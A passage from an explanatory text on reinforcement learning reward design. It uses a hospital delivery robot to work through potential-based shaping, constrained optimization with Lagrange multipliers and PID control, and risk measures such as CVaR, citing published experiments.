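The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that follows it, and the same happens at every later state. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run ends in a state whose potential is zero, the first of these terms is zero. If the run never ends, that term approaches zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases the hints add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. They shift the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones, stays the same.

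On the grid, the designer can set the potential to minus the distance to the ward. A step from distance 4 to distance 3 then pays 0.99 × (−3) + 4 = 1.03, and the step back costs 0.96. The discounted totals from four squares away are:

| Behaviour | Delivery only | With +1 for each step closer | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the ward | 9.70 | 13.64 | 13.70 |
| Go back and forth for ever | 0 | 50.25 | 4.00 |
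| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

With the potential, every behaviour receives hints with a discounted total of exactly 4. The parked robot receives 0.04 per step, a side effect of discounting. This steady reward looks alarming in a training log but doesn't change the ranking of behaviours.

According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had the result in 1975, and Ng and colleagues re-established it and added a partial converse. For any hint that is not a difference in potential, there is some environment and some task reward in which the hint makes a worse policy optimal, though it need not do damage in every task. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is still harmless.) Roughly, such a hint adds different totals along two paths between the same two states, so one can construct a task in which the better path leads by less than that difference and the hint reverses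 the order.

The robot's early design deducted 0.01 for each step away from the ward. This hint is unsafe in the same way, because steps towards the ward add nothing back. With a collision penalty of 200, the long route scores 1.8 more than the short cut, and 180 extra steps away from the ward would cancel that lead. With a collision penalty of 110, the lead is 0.09, and ten extra steps are enough. A designer who knows the building can check whether the long route has that many, but a manufacturer that trains robots for hospitals it has never seen can't. It would do better to add 0.01 for each step towards the ward, with the discount correction if rewards are discounted.

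Researchers have since found other safe forms by assuming more about the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes one by Forbes and colleagues for bonuses that encourage an agent to explore unfamiliar states. The program can give the agent such a bonus at once if it deducts the whole amount by the end of the episode, on a schedule that doesn't depend on what the agent does later. When Forbes and colleagues tested uncorrected bonuses in grid tasks, the agents settled on worse policies.

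### A potential is a starting guess

Many reinforcement learning programs keep a table of *Q-values*. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the return after taking action a in state s. After each step, the program moves the entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; a note first published in 2003) compares two such programs. One receives the hints and starts with a table of zeros, while the other receives no hints and starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s.

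Given the same experience, the program with hints corrects its entry by a fraction of

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The program without hints has entries that are higher by Φ, so its correction is a fraction of

r + γ max[Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same number, so the two tables change in step, and the gap between them stays at Φ(s) for every action in state s. A program that chooses actions by comparing the entries for one state will behave identically in both cases. The usual rules for random exploration choose actions this way. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence carries over to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

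Within those limits, a potential acts as an initial estimate of each state's value, which experience overwrites. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, meaning the return that the best policy would get from there. With that potential, the expected reward is zero for the best action in every state and negative for any worse action, so the agent doesn't need to look beyond its next step. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train an agent, but a rough estimate may be available. In one of the grid experiments by Ng and colleagues that Klassen describes, each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, an estimate of the total reward still to come.

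A poor estimate slows learning. Wiewiora points out that an agent whose initial values are too low may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal for the first time. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by sending exploration to the wrong parts of the environment.

To measure how much the choice of potential matters, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two in the lava task, one based on straight-line distance and the other on the shortest path through the opening. With the wider of two fields of view, agents trained on the shortest-path potential reached the goal in 93% of final tests, against 76% for agents with no hints and 61% for agents with the straight-line potential. The difference between the last two may be due to chance. The straight line to the goal often runs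 into the lava, which the shortest path always avoids by going through the opening.

The results were less encouraging in the task with a wall in place of lava. Agents learned it well without hints, so there was little to gain. With the narrower view, 3 of the 10 runs using the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while every run without hints did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small rewards for standing still were to blame and shifted the potential to penalize standing still instead, but 2 of 10 runs still failed. They leave the cause open. Two small tasks with ten runs per condition can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a learner can fail to find the best policy even though the theorem guarantees that hints don't change which policy is best.

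### How a run has to end

The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever a run stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which breaking this condition changes what the agent learns. From a state with potential zero, one action ends the run with a reward of 100 in a state with potential 10, and another ends it with no reward in a state with potential 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the shaped return is 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for the first action and 990 for the second, so the agent learns to choose the ending with no reward. This happens because shaping leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T) in the return, and that term depends on the final state, which the agent's actions determine.

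Setting both final potentials to zero restores the difference of 100. Grześ applies the same rule when a run stops because time is up, even if the robot is in the middle of a corridor. The corridor state can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it.

The rule causes a problem when some final states are disasters. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, every state along the way has a negative potential, so stepping into any final state gives a positive hint, whether that state is the goal or a pool of lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that, halfway to the goal, a step into lava gives a hint of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward gives about 0.12. Over the whole run, the hints add up to the same total for death and for success, so dying is never optimal. But an agent that has not yet found the goal mainly sees the positive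 hint for dying. During the first 500,000 training steps, agents with the wider view died in 22.5% of episodes without hints, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. In a simulator those deaths only waste time, but a robot learning on a working ward could harm patients, and the theorem does not rule that out.

### Why a potential cannot carry a cost

A potential doesn't work as a penalty because its effects cancel out over a trip, which is also why it doesn't change what is optimal. Suppose the designer wants the robot to keep its distance from people and sets the potential to −5 whenever it is within a metre of someone, and to 0 elsewhere. Trips are undiscounted, so the robot loses 5 each time it comes close to someone and gets 5 back when it moves away, no matter how many patients it frightens. With the collision penalty at 10, the short cut through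 the waiting room is still worth 8.8, the same as before the potential was added.

In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added a term of this kind to the straight-line potential, which lowered the potential on every square next to lava. By the theorem, this couldn't make the best policy safer. It might still have steered agents away from the lava early in training, but learning was no faster, and the early death rate was 56.3% with the term and 53.3% without it. The opening was next to lava, so the term also lowered the potential on the only way through.

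A charge without a refund can change the route. Suppose the robot passes within a metre of someone once per trip on average when it takes the short cut through the waiting room, and once in ten trips on the long route. At 5 per close pass, the short cut's score falls to 3.8 and the long route's to 6.49, so the robot takes the long route. It switches once the charge exceeds about 2.01, which is roughly what it loses by taking 40 steps. Because the charge is now part of the objective, someone has to be able to justify its size.

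How to handle close passes depends on why they are bad. If they frighten patients, the fright is a real outcome that should have its own penalty, and the hospital has to decide how much delay it would accept to avoid frightening someone. If they are bad only because some of them turn into collisions, the extra penalty overlaps with the collision penalty. A designer who added it because the robot seemed reckless should reconsider the collision penalty of 10. As a hint about where collisions tend to happen, close passes should go in a potential, where they may speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal.

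Whether the agent should get a penalty back depends on whether the harm lasts. A robot that takes a wrong turn and corrects it has lost some time, but the penalty for each step already counts that, so the penalty for the wrong turn can be returned. If the robot wakes a patient at three in the morning, the penalty should remain, because the patient is still awake after the robot leaves.

### Hints in published driving rewards

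Few designers of driving rewards seem to have asked whether their hints change what is optimal. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 had added hints to the reward, and that another two arguably had. The hints included staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles and steering straight at all times. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are partly subjective, because readers have to guess what counts as a hint when a paper never states its true objective. But it's hard to see why passengers would want a car to steer straight for its own sake.

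Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues examined most closely. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints left the best policies unchanged. Only two acknowledged using hints. One of those, by Jaritz and colleagues, reported that the hints made their simulated racing car keep trying to return to the middle of the track, which is not the fastest line through a bend. Most of the eight also compared policies by measures other than the return, so when a car crashed often, readers could not easily tell whether it had failed to maximize its reward or had maximized a bad one. Recording each run's total reward with and without the hints would have settled this and taken almost no extra work.

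Knox and colleagues cite two standard textbooks that advise against adding hints like these, Russell and Norvig's on artificial intelligence and Sutton and Barto's on reinforcement learning. Both recommend rewarding what one wants achieved, not how one thinks the agent should achieve it. Sutton and Barto would instead put knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's initial policy or initial values. Wiewiora showed that using a potential is equivalent to setting the initial values, at least for agents that learn from a table, so a designer who uses one is in effect following Sutton and Barto's advice.

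The case for hints is strongest when reward is rare. Khabibullaev and Dandekar examined how agents without hints failed in the lava task. After the early stages, most failures were timeouts, and 88% of those runs had never got past the lava line. Those agents had mostly learned to avoid the lava but couldn't find the gap. A good potential guides such agents long before they see the goal.

The potential can come from sources other than a map, and it can change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets it from a model that judges images, and *PGPO* (2026) uses the idea to divide credit among the steps of a language model's task. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential may change during training as long as each hint uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the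 time the agent reaches it. The terms then cancel in the sum as before. Bahrpeyma warns that programs that reuse stored experience can break this pairing if they update the new state's potential but not the old state's.

### Hints that fade out

A designer can also use a hint that isn't a potential and remove it before training ends. Knox and colleagues suggest this for collision penalties, because a correct penalty can stop an untrained agent from learning. Suppose an untrained robot collides on one trip in ten, even on the long route. With a collision penalty of 200, a trip is worth 7 − 20 = −13, so the robot does better to stay parked, where it learns nothing about avoiding people. With a penalty of 10, the same trip is worth 7 − 1 = 6. The designer can start at 10 and raise the penalty as the robot improves. Once it collides on fewer than 3.5% of trips, driving is worthwhile even with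 a penalty of 200.

Once the penalty reaches 200 and stays there, the objective is again the intended one, but the robot's behaviour may not yet match it. Until the penalty passes about 105, a competent robot gets more reward by crossing the waiting room than by going round it, so early training teaches it a habit that it must later unlearn. If training stops soon after the last increase, or the robot has by then stopped trying other routes, it may keep crossing the waiting room even though going round now gets more reward.

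## Setting the size of a penalty, or setting a limit instead

With a collision penalty of c, the hospital robot's shortcut is worth 9 − 0.02c by day and its long route is worth 7 − 0.001c. The long route is worth more than the shortcut once c exceeds about 105.3, but at c = 7,000 it is worth the same as staying parked.

| Collision penalty c | Best policy by day | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| below 105.3 | short cut | 1 in 50 trips |
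| 105.3 to 7,000 | long route | 1 in 1,000 trips |
| above 7,000 | stay parked | none, and no deliveries |

The hospital robot's behaviour changes in jumps as c increases. Raising c from 10 to 100 changes nothing, and neither does raising it from 200 to 5,000. At c = 100, the robot still takes the short cut. Similarly, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent with a penalty of −100 for collisions may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere.

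The middle range is wide and includes penalties such as 1,000. That choice would also suit the head nurse, because any penalty between 500 and 7,000 sends the robot by the long route at all hours. At night, when the short cut's collision probability is 0.005, the long route is better once c is above 500. But finding these thresholds requires knowing every collision probability in the building, and real designers don't know them. The thresholds also change during training. For the untrained robot that collides on one trip in ten, even the long route stops being worth driving at c = 70.

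### Fixed weights in two experiments

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) describe this problem with a simulated four-legged robot in a task called Ant-Circle. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe region was narrower than the circle, and time spent outside it carried a cost. They trained policies with fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward. There may be a usable weight between 1 and 5, but finding it would require repeated training.

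*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar jump in a simulation of the Minitaur, another four-legged robot. The reward was forward speed and the cost was the power its motors drew. The goal was a slow walk, at half a metre per second or less. The robot stood still with a weight of 0.003 on power, but with 0.001 it ran at about 1.25 metres per second and reached the end of the course early. Smaller weights left the speed almost unchanged and doubled the power use.

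Fixed weights worked better once Bohez and colleagues stopped rewarding speed above the target. They compared agents trained this way with one that minimized power subject to a minimum speed. For a target of 0.5 metres per second, the fixed weights that came closest overshot by 0.13 and used at least 251 watts. The agent with the minimum speed overshot by 0.05 and used 143 watts. But for a target of 0.1, one fixed weight came equally close (0.01 below the target instead of 0.01 above) and used less power, 104 watts against 127. Each figure averages only four training runs, but the advantage of the limit is clear at the higher speeds.

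### A limit in place of a price

In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets a limit on the expected total cost, and the training procedure determines the size of the penalty. The problem is to maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_R is the expected return from the task, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the limit.

The usual method combines the two parts in a *Lagrangian*:

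L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

λ (lambda) is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which is never negative. Training looks for the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier that minimizes it. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without bound, so that policy can't be the solution. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the typical way to solve constrained problems.

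For any given λ, the term λd is constant, so the best policy maximizes the task return minus λ times the cost, as in the ordinary penalized problem. A hand-set penalty weight is therefore a multiplier that stays fixed during training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make the same observation about methods for protecting policies against disturbed sensor readings, and replace the fixed weight with one that training adjusts.

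The simplest adjustment raises the multiplier when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the hospital will accept one collision in 200 trips, so d = 0.005, and the designer sets η at 2,000. The rewards for deliveries and steps stay the same, and there is no separate collision penalty. After each batch of trips, the training program measures the collision rate and updates λ. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the measurement is exact and the robot immediately switches to the best route for the current λ.

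On the short cut, the collision rate is 0.015 over the limit, so λ rises by 30. On the long route it is 0.004 under, so λ falls by 8. Starting from zero, the multiplier goes:

0, 30, 60, 90, 120, 112, 104, 134, 126, 118, 110, 102, 132, …

The robot takes the short cut until the multiplier λ passes 105.3, then goes round until λ drops below that value. It then crosses the waiting room for one batch, which sends λ up again. λ returns to 120 nineteen updates after first reaching it, and the cycle keeps repeating, with λ always between 98 and 134.

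In each cycle the robot spends 4 batches on the short cut and 15 on the long route. The average collision rate is (4 × 0.02 + 15 × 0.001) ÷ 19 = 0.005, exactly the limit. The best policy for this problem also takes the short cut on 4 trips in 19, or about 21%, chosen at random. Its average reward before subtracting any collision penalty is 7.42 per trip, compared with 7 for always taking the long route.

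No fixed penalty weight makes this mixture the single best choice. Always taking the short cut is best when the weight is below 105.3, and always going round is best when it is above. At exactly 105.3, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 6.89 after the penalty, so a 21% share is no better than any other.

### Overshoot, and a remedy from control engineering

Real policies change gradually, which makes the swings worse. Suppose that after each update the share of trips through the waiting room changes by a tenth of the short cut's lead, 2 − 0.019λ, and stays between 0 and 100%. The robot starts by taking the short cut on every trip. The multiplier λ passes 105.3 at the fourth update, but the robot takes several more batches to change its route. Meanwhile, collisions push λ up to 216, about twice the value needed. By the tenth update the robot has stopped using the short cut, and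 λ takes another 14 updates to fall far enough for the robot to try it again. After that, the share swings between roughly 0 and 42%.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the problem to the update rule. The multiplier is a running total of past violations. Control engineers call a rule like this *integral control*, and they know that it tends to overshoot, because the total keeps growing for as long as any violation remains. Their standard remedy, *PID control*, adds a proportional term and a derivative term:

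λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

Δ is the current violation, J_C − d. I is the running total of violations, which the program keeps at or above zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, counted as zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three K values. With K_P and K_D at zero, the formula reduces to the plain rule. The proportional term responds to a violation at once and fades as the violation shrinks. The derivative term can resist a rise in cost before the cost reaches the limit.

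The table shows the gradually adapting robot with the plain rule (K_I = 2,000) and with a proportional term of K_P = 10,000 added.

| Share of trips on the short cut | Plain rule | With proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| after 4 updates | 97% | 49% |
| after 8 updates | 39% | 24% |
| after 10 updates | 0% | 19% |
| after 20 updates | 0% | 20% |
| after 35 updates | 42% | 21% |

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots seek goals among hazards. The plain rule overshot or oscillated in most environments. For a four-legged robot, a proportional term damped the oscillations under each of four cost limits, and a derivative term removed the overshoot that remained. Raising K_I also stopped the oscillations, but the robot received less reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes from one update to the next.

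*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to learn the task at one level of penalty before the penalty rises. The policy therefore breaks the limit for longer, which may be harmless in a simulated nuclear plant but would matter on a hospital ward.

Designers still have to tune PID control. If they multiply every reward by 10, the right multiplier is also 10 times as large, and the three K values have to increase with it. Stooke and colleagues reduce this dependence by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. In one of their environments, training then looked almost the same whether rewards were a tenth or ten times their original size.

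### Goals that no weighted reward produces

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a small monitoring problem to show that the difficulty behind the robot's 21% mixture is general. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between its two options with a fair coin at every step solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

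A weighted reward that gives 1 for each step at the base and a set weight for each step in either region can't guarantee the same result. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, so the regions can't both get a third. If either weight is above 1, the agent goes to the region with the larger weight and stays there. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward.

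The reason is the standard result that problems without constraints always have a best policy that involves no chance, whereas constrained problems often need a policy that chooses at random. When the only solutions involve chance, the right weights must leave at least two policies tied. The right multiplier therefore doesn't determine which policy is best within the limit, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that it still gives the correct value of that policy. For the robot, λ = 105.3 gives a penalized return of 6.89, and adding back λd, or 0.53, gives 7.42, which is what the mixture earns.

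They then prove that an agent which keeps updating its multipliers as it acts will meet its limits in the long run with probability one. Its average reward will be within a small margin of the best possible, and the margin shrinks with the step size. The proof assumes bounded rewards, unbiased measurements and at least one policy that meets every limit with room to spare. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, not the policy in use at any particular moment. If the designer stops the robot's training when λ is 134, the robot will always go round the waiting room, but if training stops at 104, it will always cross the room and collide at four times the permitted rate.

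One solution is to average all the policies from training, but with neural networks that can require storing them all. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead include the multiplier λ in the agent's state. They train a policy to handle any value of λ, and keep updating λ after deployment. In their experiment, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

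The multiplier then records how far the agent is over or under its limits. A hospital robot built this way would cross the waiting room more readily after a period without collisions and less readily after a collision. This keeps the average collision rate where the hospital wanted it, but a patient might reasonably object to being treated differently because of last week's record.

Constraints of this kind also conflict with the independence condition that Bowling and colleagues needed for the reward hypothesis. The hospital accepts the long route but doesn't accept taking the short cut every time. By independence, replacing some of the long trips with short ones can't be an improvement, yet under the limit the mixture is better than either route alone. One can take this as evidence that rewards can't express everything people want, or doubt that anyone really wants the mixture, since its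 appeal comes from treating collisions up to the limit as if they didn't matter.

### The case against fixed penalties

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the broadest argument for limits, covering deep learning in general. They argue, for three reasons, that a fixed weighted sum is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable.

The first is that the right weight may not exist. In their example, the task is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.6, the answer has sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. No weight c makes this the minimum of cos x + c sin x. With c below 1, the minimum is at sin x = 1, which breaks the limit. With c above 1, it is at sin x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. Even at c = 1, the right answer gives a total of 1.4 and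 either extreme gives 1, so it doesn't tie with them as the robot's mixture does. The plain multiplier rule fails here too, but adding a proportional term makes it converge on the right answer.

The second reason is that finding a good weight can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier rule, 15 hit the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest weight that met the requirement. They concede that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might have found a good one. In another task, which required at least half of a network's parameters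 to be zero, the search for a weight took seven training runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. Updating multipliers made each run about 5% slower in the first task and under 2% slower in the second.

The third reason Ramirez and colleagues give is accountability. Anyone who compares two versions can see that a company has relaxed a stated limit, whereas a lower penalty weight looks like routine tuning. This is a strong argument for a hospital, whose board could debate a limit of "one collision in 200 trips" and later check whether the robot had kept to it. But Ramirez and colleagues go too far when they write that a coefficient has no meaning on its own. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, a collision penalty of 200 means that the robot should accept up to 4,000 extra steps, or 67 minutes at one step per second, to avoid one collision, and a board could debate that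 trade-off too.

Ramirez and colleagues also take up five objections. They readily accept the first, that a penalty suits a quantity one merely wants less of, such as fuel. Two more are that fixed penalties are convenient and that they are often good enough. They reply that multipliers fit into the same training programs, and that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. The remaining two objections are stronger. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and a model that meets a limit in training may break it in use. They reply that fixed penalties have the same weaknesses, which is a fair comparison but doesn't help someone who needs the limit to hold.

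Their criticism also doesn't apply to every penalty. A designer can penalize only the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, instead of the cost itself. Suppose the robot's average return is reduced by ρ times the amount by which its collision rate exceeds 0.005. Then any ρ above 105.3 makes the 21% mixture the best policy, because collisions carry no penalty up to the limit, and beyond it the penalty outweighs the return gained from further collisions. *CSPO* (2026) explains that matching the limit exactly requires a penalty with a sharp corner there, along with some technical conditions. A smooth penalty generally matches the limit only as its weight goes to infinity. If the penalty were ρ times the square of the excess, the robot's collision rate would settle at 52.6 ÷ ρ above the limit. With ρ = 10,000, its collision rate would be more than twice the permitted rate.

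Large weights make the training signal noisier and can make the policy overcautious. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to smooth the abrupt change in the penalty at the limit with a term that rewards staying well within the limit and gradually turns into a penalty as the cost crosses it. The program has to estimate the average collision rate to determine whether any of these penalties applies, so none of them is a penalty per collision.

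### Choosing the limit and the cost

Someone who sets a limit instead of a penalty still has to choose a number. For any limit between one collision in 1,000 trips and one in 50, the robot's multiplier is about 105.3, and only its mixture of policies changes. The multiplier reflects how much time the robot saves per extra collision, not how badly anyone gets hurt. With a limit of one in 2,000, the robot has to stay parked for half its trips, and the multiplier rises to 7,000. With a limit of zero, it never leaves the pharmacy. Few requirements are non-negotiable enough to justify stopping all deliveries, and a hospital that sets a limit above zero has already traded some safety for deliveries.

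A limit also gives the robot no reason to do better than the limit. If new sensors cut the collision probability on the short cut to 0.005 by day, the robot would take the short cut on every trip, even though going round would prevent four-fifths of the collisions for 40 extra steps. The designer can avoid this by keeping a collision penalty in the reward as well as adding the limit. With c = 200 and the original collision probabilities, the robot always goes round by day and the multiplier falls to zero. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) instead builds robot tasks entirely out of constraints, so that training sets all the weights. Designers who do this have to justify a threshold for every part of the task.

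A limit can't repair a badly chosen cost function either. The head nurse objected to the short cut at night. Suppose half of all trips are at night and the limit applies to the overall average. The short cut saves time worth 500 points for each extra collision at night, but only 105 by day. The best policy within the limit therefore takes the short cut on every night trip and on 21% of day trips, which favours the short cut when it endangers the people she most wanted to protect. She would need a separate cost, with its own limit, for collisions with people who can't move away.

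Bohez and colleagues instead apply a limit in each state and use a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. In the Minitaur experiment, a single multiplier made the robot alternate between walking too slowly and too fast for much of its training, while separate multipliers kept it closer to the target speed. However, some states may have no action that meets the limit, so the designer may also have to vary the limit by state.

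### Collisions on the way to the limit

Whatever the limit, a robot that learns by trial and error can exceed it while learning. In the first worked run, the robot spends its first four batches on the short cut. If each batch is 1,000 trips, that means about 80 collisions, when the limit would have allowed 20. Achiam and colleagues saw something similar late in training in Ant-Circle. Under the plain multiplier rule, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th iteration, and then it spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

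Their own method, constrained policy optimization, calculates a new multiplier at every update so that the next policy should stay within the limit. In their experiments it kept costs close to the limit for most of training. They also prove a bound on how far over the limit one update can go:

√(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the size of the update, and ε is the largest expected change in future cost, across all states, from taking one action chosen by the new policy and then following the old one. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 140. A policy that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of only 100, so the bound rules nothing out at these values. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simple multiplier methods did as well or better.

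All these methods have to estimate the cost from a limited number of trips. If the robot collides at exactly the permitted rate of one in 200, about 37% of batches of 200 trips will contain no collisions, and the multiplier will fall after each of those batches. A batch with three collisions will raise it by 20, even though the policy hasn't changed. Larger batches reduce this noise but make the program slower to respond, and rarer harms require larger batches.

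## Pricing rare harms and unlisted side effects

Neither a penalty per unit of cost nor a limit on average cost can distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones when their averages match. Suppose one robot breaks a vial on every tenth trip. Another breaks nothing on 9,999 of every 10,000 trips, but on the remaining trip it topples a cabinet and breaks 1,000 vials. Both break 0.1 vials per trip on average. A pharmacist who can replace single vials from stock, but not the whole stock at once, would much prefer the first robot.

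Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) make a related objection in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, that limits on expected cost leave roughly a 50% chance of a violation. That is about right for a cost that is spread evenly around its average. If the hospital robot's trips use exactly one battery charge on average, about half of them will end with a flat battery. The figure doesn't fit a harm that either happens or doesn't, such as a collision. The robot collides at most once per trip, so a limit of one collision in 200 trips already caps the probability of a collision at 0.5% per trip.

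### Four ways to score a risk

With a collision penalty of c = 50, the short cut has a higher average return than the long route, 8 compared with 6.95. A short-cut trip returns 9 without a collision and −41 with one, while a long-route trip returns 7 or −43. A designer who finds the short cut too dangerous can keep c at 50 and score these returns by something other than their average.

A *variance penalty* subtracts a multiple k of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. With G for the return of a trip:

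score = E[G] − k × Var[G]

The variance is 49 for the shortcut and 2.5 for the long route, so the long route scores higher once k exceeds about 0.023.

*Exponential utility* passes each return through a curve that falls more and more steeply as returns get worse. Converted back into units of return, the score is:

score = −(1/β) × ln E[e^(−βG)]

A larger β (beta) means a stronger aversion to risk. The robot's preference switches to the long route at a β of about 0.028.

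A *cap on the probability of failure*, also called a chance constraint, keeps the average as the objective but excludes policies that fail too often:

maximize E[G] subject to P(failure) ≤ δ

The designer decides what counts as failure, such as a collision or a total cost above some level. If δ, the cap on the probability of failure, is 1%, the robot can't take the shortcut every time, because 2% of those trips end in a collision. The best policy within the cap takes the shortcut on 47% of trips, chosen at random.

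*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the usual name for the mean of the worst share of outcomes. The worst 5% includes every collision, and CVaR at that level is (2 × −41 + 3 × 9) ÷ 5 = −11 for the short cut and (0.1 × −43 + 4.9 × 7) ÷ 5 = 6 for the long route.

| Measure, with c = 50 | Short cut | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 8 | 6.95 |
| Average minus 0.05 × variance | 5.55 | 6.83 |
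| Exponential utility, β = 0.1 | −4.73 | 5.62 |
| Probability of a collision | 2% | 0.1% |
| Mean of the worst 5% | −11 | 6 |

### What each measure assumes about people

Penalizing variance means assuming that people dislike good surprises as much as bad ones. A route that returns 7 on 98% of trips and 57 on the other 2% has a mean of 8 and a variance of 49, the same as the short cut, so with k = 0.05 it scores 5.55. A route that always returns 7 scores 7, although it never returns more than the first route and sometimes returns 50 less. Hardly anyone would turn down a free chance of a bonus, so variance is a poor measure of danger.

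Exponential utility assumes that someone's willingness to take a gamble doesn't depend on how well or badly the trip has gone so far. It also penalizes large losses very heavily. With β = 0.1 and an ordinary average, the long route is worth driving until c reaches 7,000. Under exponential utility with the same β, the robot does better to stay parked once c passes about 69.

A cap on the failure rate treats all failures as equally bad and ignores them as long as the rate stays below the cap. Suppose the hospital allows at most one trip in 1,000 to break more than ten vials. The robot that topples a cabinet once in 10,000 trips would meet that limit. CVaR, here the mean cost of the worst 5% of trips, takes the size of a disaster into account but gives almost no weight to ordinary trips. If a new lift saved the robot 30 steps on 95% of its trips, CVaR would hardly change.

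In the robot's case, CVaR amounts to a higher collision penalty. All the collisions fall within the worst 5%, and averaging over a twentieth of the trips makes each of them count 20 times. The scores of −11 and 6 are exactly what the ordinary average would give with c = 1,000. So whoever chooses the 5% has as much power over the robot's route as whoever chooses c:

| Share of worst trips averaged | Short cut | Long route | Best choice |
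|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 6.95 | short cut |
| 50% | 7 | 6.9 | short cut |
| 5% | −11 | 6 | long route |
| 1% | −41 | 2 | long route |
| 0.5% | −41 | −3 | stay parked |

The 5% figure is a round number, not one derived from anything about hospitals or robots. An engineer who copies it from another project is making a decision that the hospital should make.

The hospital would also have to specify what the 5% refers to, such as trips or years. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 trips a year and collisions are independent of one another. The short cut then causes about 200 collisions in an average year and about 229 in the worst 5% of years. Even in those bad years, its return is about 7.9 per trip, compared with 6.9 for the long route, so measuring by year favors the short cut. A manager who looks at annual totals sees almost no risk because good trips offset bad ones, but that offset doesn't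 reduce the harm to a patient whom the robot hits.

Whether a designer needs a risk measure depends on how c was set. If the head nurse set c by saying which gambles she would accept, c already reflects her attitude to risk, and using CVaR would count it twice. If c came from repair bills, or from Shi and Knox's questions, which compare trips with certain outcomes, c doesn't reflect her attitude to risk, and a risk measure can add it.

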